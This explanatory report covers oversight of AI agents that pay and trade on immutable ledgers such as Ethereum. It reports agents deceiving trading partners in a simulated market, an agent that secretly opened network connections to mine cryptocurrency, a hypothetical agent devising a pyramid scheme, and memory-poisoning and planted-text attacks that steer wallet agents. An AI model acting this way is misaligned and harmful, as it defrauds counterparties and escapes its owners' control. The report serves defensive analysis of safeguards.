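# Reversibility and human oversight when AI agents transact on immutable ledgers

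## How a ledger transaction becomes final and how an AI agent makes one

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Some agents have access to digital money and can pay for services, trade tokens or deploy programs on public ledgers such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. These ledgers are immutable, which means that no single party can erase or change an entry once the network has accepted it. This is a problem for whoever is responsible for the agent, because much of the ordinary oversight of software and staff consists of noticing mistakes and undoing them, and a ledger offers few ways to undo them. What can be undone, and until when, depends on how a transaction goes from an instruction to a permanent entry.

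### Ledgers, keys and tokens

A public ledger is a list of transactions. Many computers, called nodes, keep matching copies of it and group new transactions into blocks. Each block contains the previous block's hash, a short value computed from that block's contents. Altering an old transaction changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Anyone who wants to change an old transaction therefore has to rebuild every later block and get the rest of the network to accept the result.

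An address on the ledger works like an account number, and anyone can send assets to it. Sending assets from it takes a private key, a secret number that the owner's software uses to compute a digital signature. A wallet is the software or service that holds or uses private keys. Nodes can check that the signature fits the address without learning the key, but they do not check who is behind the signature or whether that person's employer approved the payment. Whoever can use the key controls the assets. Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* reports that thieves have generally not attacked the underlying cryptography, and that a common approach is to hack into a company's computers and steal its keys.

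Bitcoin and Ethereum each have their own currency (Ethereum's is ether, or ETH). Ethereum also stores smart contracts, programs that hold assets and move them by their own rules when somebody calls them. Most tokens are balances in a smart contract's table of who owns how much. A stablecoin is a token meant to match the value of a currency; Circle's USDC, for example, tracks the dollar. Sending a stablecoin therefore means calling the issuer's contract, which lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's.

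### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a company sends 50 USDC, a stablecoin, to a supplier on Ethereum. The steps below follow *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, applied to this payment.

1. **Instruction.** A person or a program writes out the transaction: which contract to call, which address to pay, how much, and what fee to offer. So far it is only data, and deleting it costs nothing.
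2. **Signing.** The wallet computes a signature over exactly those contents. Changing the amount or the recipient afterwards makes the signature invalid.
3. **Waiting pool.** A node checks the signature and the sender's ability to pay the fee, adds the transaction to its list of pending ones (the mempool) and passes it on to other nodes. The sender can still try to replace it with a conflicting transaction that pays more, but nothing guarantees that the replacement gets in first.
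4. **Inclusion in a block.** Every 12 seconds the network picks one validator at random to propose the next block. Validators are operators who have deposited ether as security for good behaviour. The others re-execute the transactions in the proposed block and vote on it. The supplier's balance is now 50 USDC higher.
5. **Finality.** After enough further voting, the block can no longer drop out of the chain under the ledger's ordinary rules.

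The company loses control of a payment well before it becomes final. Once a signed transaction leaves the wallet, anyone who has a copy can broadcast it, so the company can reliably stop the payment only before step 2. Pending transactions in the pool are also usually public, and traders can profit by placing their own before or around them. This matters little for a plain payment but a lot for a trade.

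### Two kinds of finality

A Bitcoin transaction never becomes absolutely final. Nodes compete to add blocks by using computing power, and they follow the chain that took the most computation to build. An attacker can therefore pay somebody, secretly build a rival chain in which the payment goes back to himself, and publish it if it overtakes the honest chain. Satoshi Nakamoto calculated how likely such an attack is to succeed in *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that proposed the system.

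Call the attacker's share of computing power q and the honest share p. If q is smaller than p, an attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up with probability (q/p)^z. With a tenth of the power, q/p is one ninth, so the chance is about 11% from one block behind and about 1% from two. But the attacker has also been working while the recipient waited, and may already have found some blocks. Nakamoto treats that head start as a Poisson variable with mean λ = z·q/p and averages over it:

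P = 1 − Σ (λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summing over k from 0 to z

For the attacker with 10% of the power, the probability of a reversal is 20.5% once one block is added after the payment's own, 1.3% after three, 0.09% after five and 0.024% after six. At roughly ten minutes a block, six blocks take about an hour. The probability falls quickly but never reaches zero, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of the attacker's share of the power. If the attacker has 30%, the recipient must wait 24 blocks for the probability to fall below 0.1%, and an attacker with half or more always catches up eventually.

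Ethereum offers firmer finality, on a fixed schedule. It divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. The first block of each epoch is a checkpoint. Votes representing two-thirds of all deposited ether "justify" a checkpoint in one round and finalise it in the next. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to make this faster, calculates that it takes at least two epochs, which is 768 seconds, or 12.8 minutes. Since the average transaction lands halfway through an epoch, the expected wait is 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. The usual figure of "13 minutes" is therefore closer to the minimum than to the average. In normal operation, the newest 63 to 95 blocks are not yet final.

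A financial penalty protects finalised Ethereum blocks, making them very expensive but not physically impossible to reverse. Two conflicting histories would each need two-thirds of the votes to become final, so validators holding at least a third of the deposited ether would have to vote for both, and the protocol destroys the deposits of validators who sign contradictory votes. When Edgington wrote, a third came to almost 13 million ETH. That is about $21 billion at the $1,630 price that Investing News Network's *Today's Crypto News* (2026) gave for 30 November. It was worth over a billion dollars less three days later, when finanzen.ch's *So entwickeln sich Bitcoin, Ripple & Co am Mittag am Kryptomarkt* (2026) put ether at $1,520. The penalty protects a block only once it is final, and during network trouble Ethereum keeps adding blocks while finality falls behind, sometimes far behind.

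These timings were current in early December 2026. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the next major upgrade was still on test networks, with no date for the live network. Its main changes concern how validators build and process blocks. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* expected the live version in late January or early February, and noted that the research group EthLabs had shelved its proposal to cut slots from 12 seconds to 10. Edgington aims for finality in about ten seconds through a series of upgrades, the first of which might come in 2027.

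Some ledgers, such as Circle's Arc, already have no state between pending and final. According to Arc's *Transaction Lifecycle*, a transaction becomes final as soon as the network commits its block. Finality is less clear on a layer 2, a ledger that runs on top of another. Many layer 2 ledgers built on Ethereum accept deposits after only a few slots, Edgington writes, so a reshuffle of Ethereum's newest blocks could force a reshuffle on the layer 2 as well. Circle's service for moving USDC between ledgers offers the same trade-off between speed and finality. Its standard route waits about 15 minutes for Ethereum's finality, while its fast route waits about 20 seconds, charges a fee and caps the total amount in transit.

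Slow finality is a risk to the recipient, and it gives the sender (or the sender's supervisor) no right to cancel a payment in the minutes before it becomes final. When a block drops out by accident, its transactions usually return to the waiting pool and enter another block, so a mistaken payment still goes through. Reversing a payment deliberately means attacking the network.

### The record and the effect

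So the entry stays. Whether the money stays where it went is a different matter, and writing about ledgers often runs the two together. If the company pays the wrong supplier and the supplier is honest, the supplier can sign a new transaction that sends the 50 USDC back. The ledger then shows two transfers instead of one, and the company is out of pocket only by the fees. A transaction that offsets an earlier one in this way is a compensating transaction. What the company cannot do is compel it. The ledger's ordinary rules contain no procedure by which a payer, a court or a majority of users can move assets out of an address without the signature that the address requires. (Outside the ordinary rules there are exceptions: a stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze it, and a community can in an extreme case split the chain.)

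It helps to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on who can undo the effect of an action, how much of it they can undo, for how long and at what cost. A mistaken payment to a regular supplier looks the same on the ledger as one to a thief, but only the supplier is likely to send the money back.

Older payment systems have institutions that can reverse a payment or ask for it back, which the ledger lacks. In a card chargeback, the customer disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card, and under the card network's rules that bank can take the money back from the merchant's side even if the merchant objects. A bank recall is weaker. The sending bank asks the receiving bank to return a transfer, and the outcome often depends on whether the money is still in the account and whether the account holder agrees. But there is at least a bank to ask and an identified account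 holder.

Nakamoto deliberately left out a way to reverse payments. Nakamoto argues that financial institutions can't offer truly irreversible payments because they can't avoid mediating disputes, and that mediation costs money, rules out small casual transactions and makes merchants wary of their customers. Irreversible payments would protect sellers from fraud, and buyers could protect themselves with escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the goods arrive. An AI agent that makes purchases is a buyer, so its owner has to build that protection, which isn't there by default.

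### From a model's output to a signature

A language model produces only text, so it cannot sign a transaction by itself. It can use tools provided by the software around it by writing a structured request, known as a tool call. For a payment, the request might include a supplier's address and an amount. Ordinary code turns the request into a transaction and passes it to the signer, meaning whichever component can use the private key. Payment protocols for agents standardise parts of this exchange. From the signature onwards, the five steps above run the same way as they do for a person, and the signature does not show whether a human, a script or a model began the process.

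*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, locates the difficulty where a model's output reaches the ledger. That output can vary between runs on identical input, and an attacker can sometimes steer it by planting text where the model will process it. The ledger executes any transaction with a valid signature, in the same way every time. Alqithami contrasts the ledger with an ordinary web service such as a weather feed, where errors do little harm and can be reversed. That example understates the risk of web services, many of which can also lose a company money, but their credentials still differ from a ledger's. A web service issues an access key with a defined scope and can revoke it. A private key is what Alqithami calls a "bearer asset", which gives whoever holds it full authority over the assets until they are gone. Its owner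 cannot cancel it like a lost card, and can only try to move the assets to a new address before somebody else does.

A good deal therefore hangs on who holds the key, and there are three common arrangements.

**The agent holds the key.** The key sits in the agent's own software environment, and a tool call directly produces a signature. This is quick to set up and needs nobody else's cooperation, but one bad tool call, or anyone who copies the key, can send the whole balance anywhere. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) judges the model in which "possession of the key equals unilateral control" a poor fit for autonomous agents, which is hard to dispute unless the balance is so small that losing all of it would not matter.

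**A custodian signs for the agent.** A specialised firm, or a separate department of the same company, keeps the key and signs transactions at the agent's request. The agent holds only a login, which the company can revoke. The custodian can apply rules and refuse to sign, and it can split the key among several machines so that no single break-in exposes it. Once the custodian has signed, it has no more power over the transfer than anyone else. A custodian that automatically signs every well-formed request protects the key, but the agent can still lose funds by mistake. The company also depends on the custodian being honest and keeping its systems running.

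**A smart-contract account gives the agent limited authority.** With an ordinary Ethereum account, a valid signature from the account's key can authorize any transaction. In a smart-contract account, a program on the ledger sets the rules. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the two standards behind this: ERC-4337, which lets such accounts operate without changes to Ethereum itself, and the later EIP-7702, which lets an ordinary account use a contract's code. The owner can give the agent its own key that works only for certain amounts, recipients or dates. The nodes execute the account's program, so a transaction outside these limits fails whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker has complete control of the agent's software.

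That last property makes smart-contract accounts look the most promising of the three for oversight, but the program may contain errors. *Toward Web 4.0* cites security evaluations that found an average of 10.2% of wallet contracts on ledgers vulnerable. Under EIP-7702, the account's original key also keeps its full power, so somebody still has to guard it. And a wrong payment within the limits still becomes final. Companies can also combine arrangements. For instance, a custodian can hold the owner's key to a smart-contract account while the agent holds the limited one.

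### A purchasing agent

The example from here on is an invented company whose purchasing agent buys data, computing time and small software services. The agent can spend $200,000 in a stablecoin and makes 400 payments a day, averaging $50. It spends $20,000 a day, so the balance covers ten days of normal work.

If the payments are spread evenly around the clock, one goes out every 3.6 minutes. Ethereum takes an average of 16 minutes to finalize a transaction, so at any given moment four or five payments are in a block but not yet final. An employee who reviews the previous day's payments each morning will find them all final, barring network trouble. If the agent holds an unrestricted key, a transfer of the entire $200,000, equal to 4,000 ordinary purchases, needs only one signature and becomes final in an average of 16 minutes, just as a $50 transfer does.

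## What human oversight loses when mistakes cannot be undone

Human oversight of an AI agent depends on three powers. Prevention stops a bad action before it happens, for example when a custodian refuses to sign a transaction. Interruption stops an action, or a series of them, already under way. Correction reverses the effect afterwards or compensates for the loss. A manager lets a new buyer place orders unsupervised because most wrong orders can be returned, and an auditor checks only a sample of last month's invoices because the company can usually reclaim an overpayment. Both practices are much riskier when the money cannot be recovered.

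### Correction and interruption in a conventional market

The US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how much correction can do. Share prices fell steeply and rebounded within about half an hour. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the joint report of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a cent or less, others for as much as $100,000. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price soon began to recover. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, agreed to cancel every trade beyond the 60% threshold, so investors who had sold shares for a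 cent got them back.

The exchanges could cancel the trades because they knew the brokers on both sides and already had rules for clearly erroneous trades. US share trades also took three business days to settle at the time, so the exchanges were mostly cancelling promises to pay rather than recovering money. On a ledger, a trade can settle as soon as it is made, which leaves no promise to cancel.

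An honest supplier might refund the company, or a stablecoin's issuer might freeze the funds, but the company cannot count on either. Although it may be unable to reverse the payment, it can still correct the agent. The ledger permanently records what the agent sent and to which address, and staff can use that record to fix the fault before the next purchase.

The faster an agent spends, the less money a human can save by stopping it. If a fault made the purchasing agent send a $50 payment every second instead of every 3.6 minutes, it would empty a full wallet of $200,000 in 67 minutes. An employee who stopped the agent after ten minutes would save $170,000, but the whole balance would be lost if the employee were asleep. Even a fast reaction would be useless if the agent sent the whole balance in a single transfer. Alqithami makes a similar point about manipulated agents, which could drain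 a wallet before any human could intervene.

Oversight therefore depends mostly on prevention, when the overseer knows least about the action. Prevention also requires people to stay alert. *SoK* (2025), a review of security and privacy in blockchain agents, lists over-reliance among the risks, because people who trust an agent too much stop checking it and let bad actions through. Where mistakes can be corrected, an end-of-month review can still catch a careless approval.

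### What rare errors cost

The purchasing agent makes 400 payments a day, or 146,000 a year. Assume, for illustration, that one payment in 1,000 goes wrong in an ordinary way, such as a duplicate order, and the company loses the $50 it paid. Assume also that one in 100,000 goes wrong and empties the wallet, and that the company refills it to $200,000 each time.

| Error | Chance per payment | Loss each time | Expected number a year | Expected loss a year |
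|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong payment | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | 146 | $7,300 |
| Emptied wallet | 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | 1.46 | $292,000 |

The ordinary errors cost $20 a day before any money is recovered, which many companies would accept. The large error is a hundred times rarer and costs forty times as much. Recovery probably widens this difference in cost, since regular suppliers will return some mistaken payments but a thief who has taken the whole wallet won't.

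If the company shuts the agent down after the first such loss instead of refilling the wallet, the expected loss over a year is still about $154,000, because the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − e^(−1.46), or about 77%. An error this large is realistic. Marino and Juels report in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025, revised 2026) that an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 when it meant to tip them $100.

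The large error would have to occur less than once in four million payments to cost no more than the small ones. Testing cannot realistically establish a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, if n payments in a row pass without a particular error, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Showing that the wallet-emptying error is rarer than one in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 payments without it, or about two years of normal work. Showing that it is rarer than one in four million takes 12 million payments, or 82 years. After a few good months, the company knows a lot about the $20 a day it loses to small errors but almost nothing about the risk of losing $292,000 at once. It has far more control over how much money a single error can reach than over how rare the large error is.

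### How often agents go wrong in ledger tasks

No published experiment has measured the error rate of an agent that buys data and computing time all day, but experiments have tested the abilities it would need, starting with turning a request into the right transaction.

*Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 300 days of real Ethereum activity, with 29,921 tasks that need one transaction and 1,575 that need several. A language model inferred from each transaction what a user might have typed to request it, so the requests may be tidier than real ones. The study tested 16 models by running their transactions on a copy of Ethereum, set to the moment just before the original transaction, and comparing the changes in balances with the original's, allowing a difference of less than 1%. Well-formed transactions often failed to produce the intended change. If such a transaction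 doesn't execute, it moves no money and costs at most a fee. The dangerous failures are transactions that execute but do something else, which a check of the transaction's format cannot catch.

Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, tested a wallet agent from Yin's own company with 60 prompts, each aimed at a known type of fault. A refusal or a clarifying question counted as a pass if going ahead would have been wrong. Running on Anthropic's Claude, the agent had a pass rate of 81.7% with the company's safeguards and 10.2% without them. On a model from MiniMax, the rates were 86.7% and 10.0%. The safeguards made little difference on Google's small Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, with rates of 60.0% and 56.7%, because that model declined to act on most of the prompts anyway. The tests without safeguards scored only what the model proposed in a single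 turn, with no transaction carried out, and Yin has not released the data.

Yin's log of live use is small, with 108 operations since April 2026, but it involves real money. In one incident, the software reported that a swap of 200 USDT, another dollar stablecoin, had failed when it had gone through, and a retry repeated the swap. Retrying after an error is sensible with most online services, where somebody can refund a duplicate order.

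The safeguards are meant to guarantee what Yin calls execution fidelity. Write τ for the transaction that the agent shows before acting, and real(σ) for everything that takes effect on the ledger during a session σ. The condition is

real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τ}}

Yin proves that seven rules ensure that either nothing happens or the transaction happens exactly as displayed, and only once. The proof assumes correct code, safe keys, honest data from the network and no reorganisation of the ledger. One rule forbids a retry until the agent has confirmed on the ledger that the first attempt had no effect. The assumption of correct code failed in Yin's own system. A setting that meant "not confirmed" arrived as the word "false", and because the program treated any non-empty text as true, it counted an unconfirmed request as confirmed.

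Even with perfect fidelity, τ may not be what the user wanted. Yin argues that a person can check this at a glance, which is plausible for one transfer but less so for 400 a day. When no person is present, as is nearly always the case for a purchasing agent, the system checks only whether the agent has permission for that kind of action. If an agent with permission to make transfers misreads "send one" as "send ten", the system lets it send ten.

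An agent also needs correct facts before it decides anything. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 178 questions about cryptocurrency markets, such as where certain funds had moved or how a project's token worked. Some of the researchers work for a company in this market. No model signed a transaction. Without tools, the models answered between 12% and 28% of the questions correctly. With 23 tools that together could supply every answer, the best model, GPT-5, reached 67.4%. Sixteen junior analysts averaged 80%, but on only a tenth of the questions, too few to measure the gap precisely. The models searched the web or Twitter in 55.5% of their tool calls, even where a specialised tool gave the answer directly. All 17 models gave a wrong answer when asked how many tokens a platform had launched in a month, which required only a single query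 to a data service.

Dai and colleagues also object to the common practice of giving a model several attempts at a question and scoring it as correct if any attempt succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on the first attempt and 62.4% within five. The lower figure is the relevant one for an agent that makes irreversible payments based on its first answer, because it cannot discard bad attempts as someone drafting a report can.

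The most worrying results concern manipulation, where someone plants text for the agent to read. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 135 multi-step tasks, including transfers, trades and votes, and on 564 cases in which an attacker tries to change what the agent does. The misleading text came either from an outside source or from the agent's stored record of its past work. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, resisted nearly all the outside text but did what the attacker wanted in 55.1% of the cases with false records. That percentage describes an old generation of models.

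In some runs of the experiment, the researchers instructed the agent to ask the user for confirmation before any financial transaction. This helped a good deal against attacks through outside text, but false records often got the agent to proceed anyway. Whatever the model, such an instruction relies on the judgement that the attacker has compromised, so it can't replace a signer that can refuse the transaction.

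Patlan and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model on examples of such manipulation, which cut the attackers' success rate on simple one-step tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. About two of 121 attacks still succeeded, and all were of the type the model had trained on. With no attack, the trained model still failed about one in eight simple tasks.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in a simulated second-hand market, without a ledger, where 100 agents trade with each other. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took turns controlling 20 of the agents for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, in 15.4% of the deals where these agents were the sellers, both sides confirmed completion and the platform recorded the deal as complete, although the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. All five models tried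 to promise one item to several buyers, and did so more often when the researchers added targets and deadlines. The market made double promises easier because, unlike many real platforms, it did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. A purchasing agent that pays because a platform has recorded a deal as complete may have made an irreversible payment for nothing.

### What an undo is worth

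In 1974, economists worked out why an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard than a reversible one. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If better information may arrive later, an irreversible action gives up the chance to use it. This loss is easy to overlook, and it matters even for somebody who doesn't mind risk. The value of keeping the choice open is known as option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

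Take an action that gains 10 with a probability of 95% and loses 100 with a probability of 5%.

- Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- Paying 1 to wait until the outcome is known, and then acting only if it is good, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.
- Acting at once with the ability to undo a bad outcome for 2 is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4.

Acting at once is the worst of the three choices, even though its expected value of 4.5 passes the simple test of being above zero. Having an undo option is better than waiting because waiting subtracts 1 from the value of every action, while undoing subtracts 2 only after a mistake, an average of 0.1 per action.

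The example assumes that the undo always works, and on a ledger it rarely does. If it works with probability r, and a failed attempt means the full loss of 100, then acting with an undo is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × (2r + 100(1 − r)). This beats waiting only if r is above about 82%. A refund that depends on a stranger's goodwill, or a freeze that may come too late, will usually fall short of that, and then it is better to wait. (Waiting has to reveal the truth, of course. An hour's delay during which nobody looks at the transaction costs money and adds no information.)

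The same reasoning limits how much the company should spend on preventing the purchasing agent's errors. An ordinary error costs $50 once in 1,000 payments, or 5 cents per payment, so a check aimed only at ordinary errors has to cost less than that, and no human review does. An emptied wallet costs $200,000 once in 100,000 payments, or $2 per payment, so the company could spend up to $800 a day on a measure that ruled it out. It therefore makes much more sense to block or greatly slow any transfer of the whole balance than to have a person approve every $50 purchase.

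### Harm that continues after the agent stops

So far the losses have fallen on the agent's owner, who chose to take the risk. Marino and Juels are more concerned about harm to other people. They argue that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates kinds of harm that do not arise with ordinary money. They point to immutability, the absence of a bank that could halt a payment, addresses that do not show who owns them, and contracts that pay out automatically, which let strangers trade without trusting each other.

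In one example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Victims may be unable to find out who is behind it, and the agent can collect the proceeds and spend them on further harm. It can also publish contracts that automatically pay strangers for their help, including illegal help, without telling them they are working for a machine. If the owner notices and switches the agent off, the contract stays on the ledger and keeps taking money.

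Deploying a contract is the step that matters most for oversight. Overseers normally stop an agent on the assumption that the harm will stop too, but a deployed contract can keep causing harm after the agent has stopped. That harm may continue "well into the foreseeable future", in Marino and Juels's words, whether it results from a programming mistake or fraud. An agent that only sends payments does not pose this problem, so permission to deploy contracts is separate from permission to pay and gives the agent more power. Withholding that permission may not be enough, however. Marino and Juels mention researchers at Alibaba who found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although no one had told it to.

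Marino and Juels record several objections to their own argument, including that ledgers are less immutable and less anonymous than their reputation suggests. Exchanges identify customers, stablecoin issuers freeze funds, investigators trace payments through the public record, some contracts include a way to undo or disable them, and Ethereum once rolled back a theft. Marino and Juels accept this and reply that these exceptions make the harms milder, and that their proposed defences often depend on such exceptions.

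This concession goes further than Marino and Juels seem to allow. They write elsewhere that when an agent sends funds to a wrong address, "no entity has the power to undo it", which is too strong for any token whose issuer can freeze or confiscate it. A company whose agent pays only in such a token can ask the issuer to recover the funds, but has no right to recovery. The issuer has to agree and act before the recipient exchanges the token for something that nobody can freeze, and people still dispute who may override a ledger. As Marino and Juels point out, an agent that is trying to avoid controls, or an attacker who is steering one, can also choose assets and exchanges that lack them. These gaps in immutability therefore help most with honest mistakes that somebody notices quickly.

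Another objection is that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now carried out by agents. People ran pyramid schemes through smart contracts long before agents could. Marino and Juels answer that agents differ because they operate at scale, make errors or pursue goals their owners did not intend, adopt intermediate goals such as acquiring money, and may develop dangerous capabilities. Part of this reply is weak, because conventional trading programs also operate at scale and make expensive errors. But those programs do not respond to a vague instruction such as "increase the holdings" by devising a fraud, or change course because of a sentence on a web page. An AI agent does add something here, since its owner may be responsible for a contract that no human thought of.

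It's doubtful that this makes the harm "categorically" new, as Marino and Juels claim. A computer worm also keeps spreading after its author has gone, and money sent by bank transfer to a fraudster is often lost for good. The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and they offer no case of an agent launching one on its own initiative. Overseers don't need to settle whether the harm is new, however, because either way, harm that continues after the agent is shut down has to be dealt with before the agent gets the ability to cause it.

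Their paper also notes the view that the underlying problems of error, misuse and misaligned goals are overblown or will prove solvable. The training result from Patlan and colleagues gives that view some support. But a 1.7% success rate for attackers is still far too high for an agent holding the $200,000, because the expected loss from each attempt to take it is $3,400.

### What payees gain from finality

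Everything above is from the payer's point of view. Finality is much of what attracts payees to ledger payments, and the argument for it goes well beyond the convenience to merchants that Nakamoto had in mind.

A supplier that sells the purchasing agent an hour of computing time for $50 can't take the hour back once it is over. If payment is final, the supplier can begin work as soon as the money settles, without knowing or trusting the customer. If the customer could reverse the payment for 60 days, the supplier would in effect be lending a stranger $50 for that time. At a profit of $2.50 per sale, one reversed payment would cost it $47.50, the profit on 19 other sales. It would have to raise its prices, demand identification or turn away small unknown customers, such as an AI agent with a new address.

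A right to reverse transactions also invites false claims. A buyer of data can copy the file, claim that it never arrived and ask for a refund, and the seller will struggle to prove otherwise. Card merchants already face this problem with human customers. An agent could file thousands of these claims at almost no cost, while the seller would have to investigate each one, and an hour of staff time could cost more than refunding a $50 sale.

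If the supplier has already spent the $50 on electricity, a reversal leaves it short of money, and perhaps its creditors in turn, so everybody in the chain has to hold money in reserve. Banks also want to be certain that payments from other banks won't be reversed. Payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, are final and irrevocable once the system has processed them, although the banks at either end are identified and a court can order one of them to pay the money back in a new transfer. Cancelling trades in May 2010 was plainly useful, but it also had a drawback. The regulators noted in their joint report that uncertainty over which trades the exchanges will cancel can make traders less willing to trade, and willing traders were badly needed that afternoon.

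It also matters who would hold the power to reverse payments. Anyone who can reverse a mistaken payment can also reverse a correct one, through error, bribery or political pressure, and a thief who steals that power can take money that people thought was safe. When the company's own agent sells something, the company benefits if no one can reverse the payment.

These are strong reasons, but finality protects dishonest payees as much as honest ones. When agents in Wang and colleagues' simulation were told to exploit other traders, the share of completed sales with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, and most of the increase in earnings came from items the sellers had never held. If agents learn to sell this way in real markets, buyers will need protection as much as sellers do.

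An honest payee mainly needs to know when the money is safe, and that does not have to happen within minutes. When a company buys $50 of computing time, the supplier has the stronger claim to quick finality, because it has already delivered and the company can lose only $50. When the company transfers $200,000 to an address it has never paid before, the company has the stronger claim to a delay, and few legitimate payees would be seriously harmed by waiting a day.

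## Deciding which of an agent's actions can be undone

A $50 purchase and a transfer of the whole balance need different treatment, so whoever sets up an agent has to list everything it can do and grade each action by how fully someone could undo it. The list should cover everything the signer would accept, which may be far more than the job requires. For example, an agent that only needs to buy data can also borrow money and publish contracts if its key is unrestricted.

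The grade depends on whether anyone can undo the effect, who can do so, by when, how much money or effort it would take, and how far the harm can spread in the meantime.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who | Until when | Cost of undoing | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the ledger's own coin | Only by a refund | The recipient | No deadline, but the recipient may spend it | Network fee | The amount sent |
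| Transfer of a freezable stablecoin | By a refund, or sometimes through the issuer | The recipient or the issuer | For the issuer, until the recipient exchanges it | Network fee, or a slow request to the issuer | The amount sent |
| Token swap | By trading back at a loss | The agent | While the new token has buyers | Trading fees and a worse price | The whole sum, if the new token collapses |
| Token approval (permission for a contract to spend later) | Yes, until the spender uses it | The token's owner | Before the spender acts | Network fee | Up to the approved amount |
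| Bridge transfer (to another ledger) | By sending the tokens back | Whoever controls the receiving address | After arrival, while the bridge works | Fees in both directions | The whole sum, if the bridge fails |
| Borrowing against collateral | By repaying | The borrower | Before the lending contract sells the collateral | Interest and fees | Loss of collateral |
| Governance vote (on a project's rules or funds) | Usually not, though some systems let voters change their vote | The voter | Until voting closes | Network fee, if any | Whatever the proposal does to the project's users |
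| Deployment of a fixed contract | No | Nobody | Never | A new contract, and persuading users to move | Everything users put in |
| Deployment of an upgradeable contract | Its future behaviour only | Whoever holds the upgrade key | At any time, but not for past losses | New code and a network fee | Everything users put in before the repair |
| Publication of a secret | No | Nobody | Never | Replacing the secret everywhere | Everything the secret protects |

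*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades 536 software tools that agents use and sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A ledger meets the first condition because it keeps every past balance, but a payment fails the third because its purpose is for somebody else to receive the money. Publishing a secret also fails the third, because readers still know the secret after the message is deleted.

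Waghmare and Sufi grade a tool by its worst effect and treat anything unrecognised as irreversible. Both rules make sense on a ledger, where a single contract call can combine a swap, an approval and a loan. The grades still involve judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft grades, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The new grade matched the draft in 75 cases and was stricter in 67.

A transaction's details can also change its grade. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a post on the payments blog fintechpov, describes an agent that sends USDC to the right address on the wrong ledger. A smart-contract account on Ethereum may not exist at the same address on Base, a layer 2, so the recipient may be unable to reach the money. The usual checks pass because the amount is normal and the address is on the approved list. Each entry on that list should therefore specify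 the ledger and token as well as the address.

### Approvals, swaps and contracts

A token approval can be harmful even though it moves no money. Under ERC-20, the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow, the owner calls the approve function, and the token's contract records that a particular spender may take up to a certain amount. The spender, usually another contract, can later send those tokens anywhere without another signature from the owner. The owner can revoke the permission by setting the amount to zero, but this does not bring back tokens the spender has already taken. The revocation also has to wait in the public pool of pending transactions, where a dishonest spender can see it and pay a higher fee to have its own transfer processed first.

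Many applications ask for unlimited approval, which saves users the fee for a new approval each time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, counted 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021, of which 60% were unlimited. All 22 applications they examined asked for unlimited approval, and only 5 of 31 applications and wallets let users change the amount. The application UniCat used such approvals in 2020 to steal over $140,000, including tokens that users had never deposited with it. Users can also lose money through legitimate applications. In 2021 a hacker took more than $15 million through a flaw in Furucombo, a service that users had approved.

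If, to make one $50 purchase, the purchasing agent gives a seller's contract unlimited approval, the contract can take the entire $200,000 in the wallet, and more when the company refills it. A spending limit that counts only transfers would not count the approval when the agent signed it. Approving exactly $50 caps the loss at $50 but adds an extra network fee to each purchase.

A swap looks easier to reverse, because the agent can trade back without anyone's permission. On many ledger exchanges, the agent trades with a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets the price by the ratio between them. If the pool holds x of the token the agent pays with and y of the token it wants, then paying an amount a, with a fee rate f, buys

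y · a(1 − f) / (x + a(1 − f))

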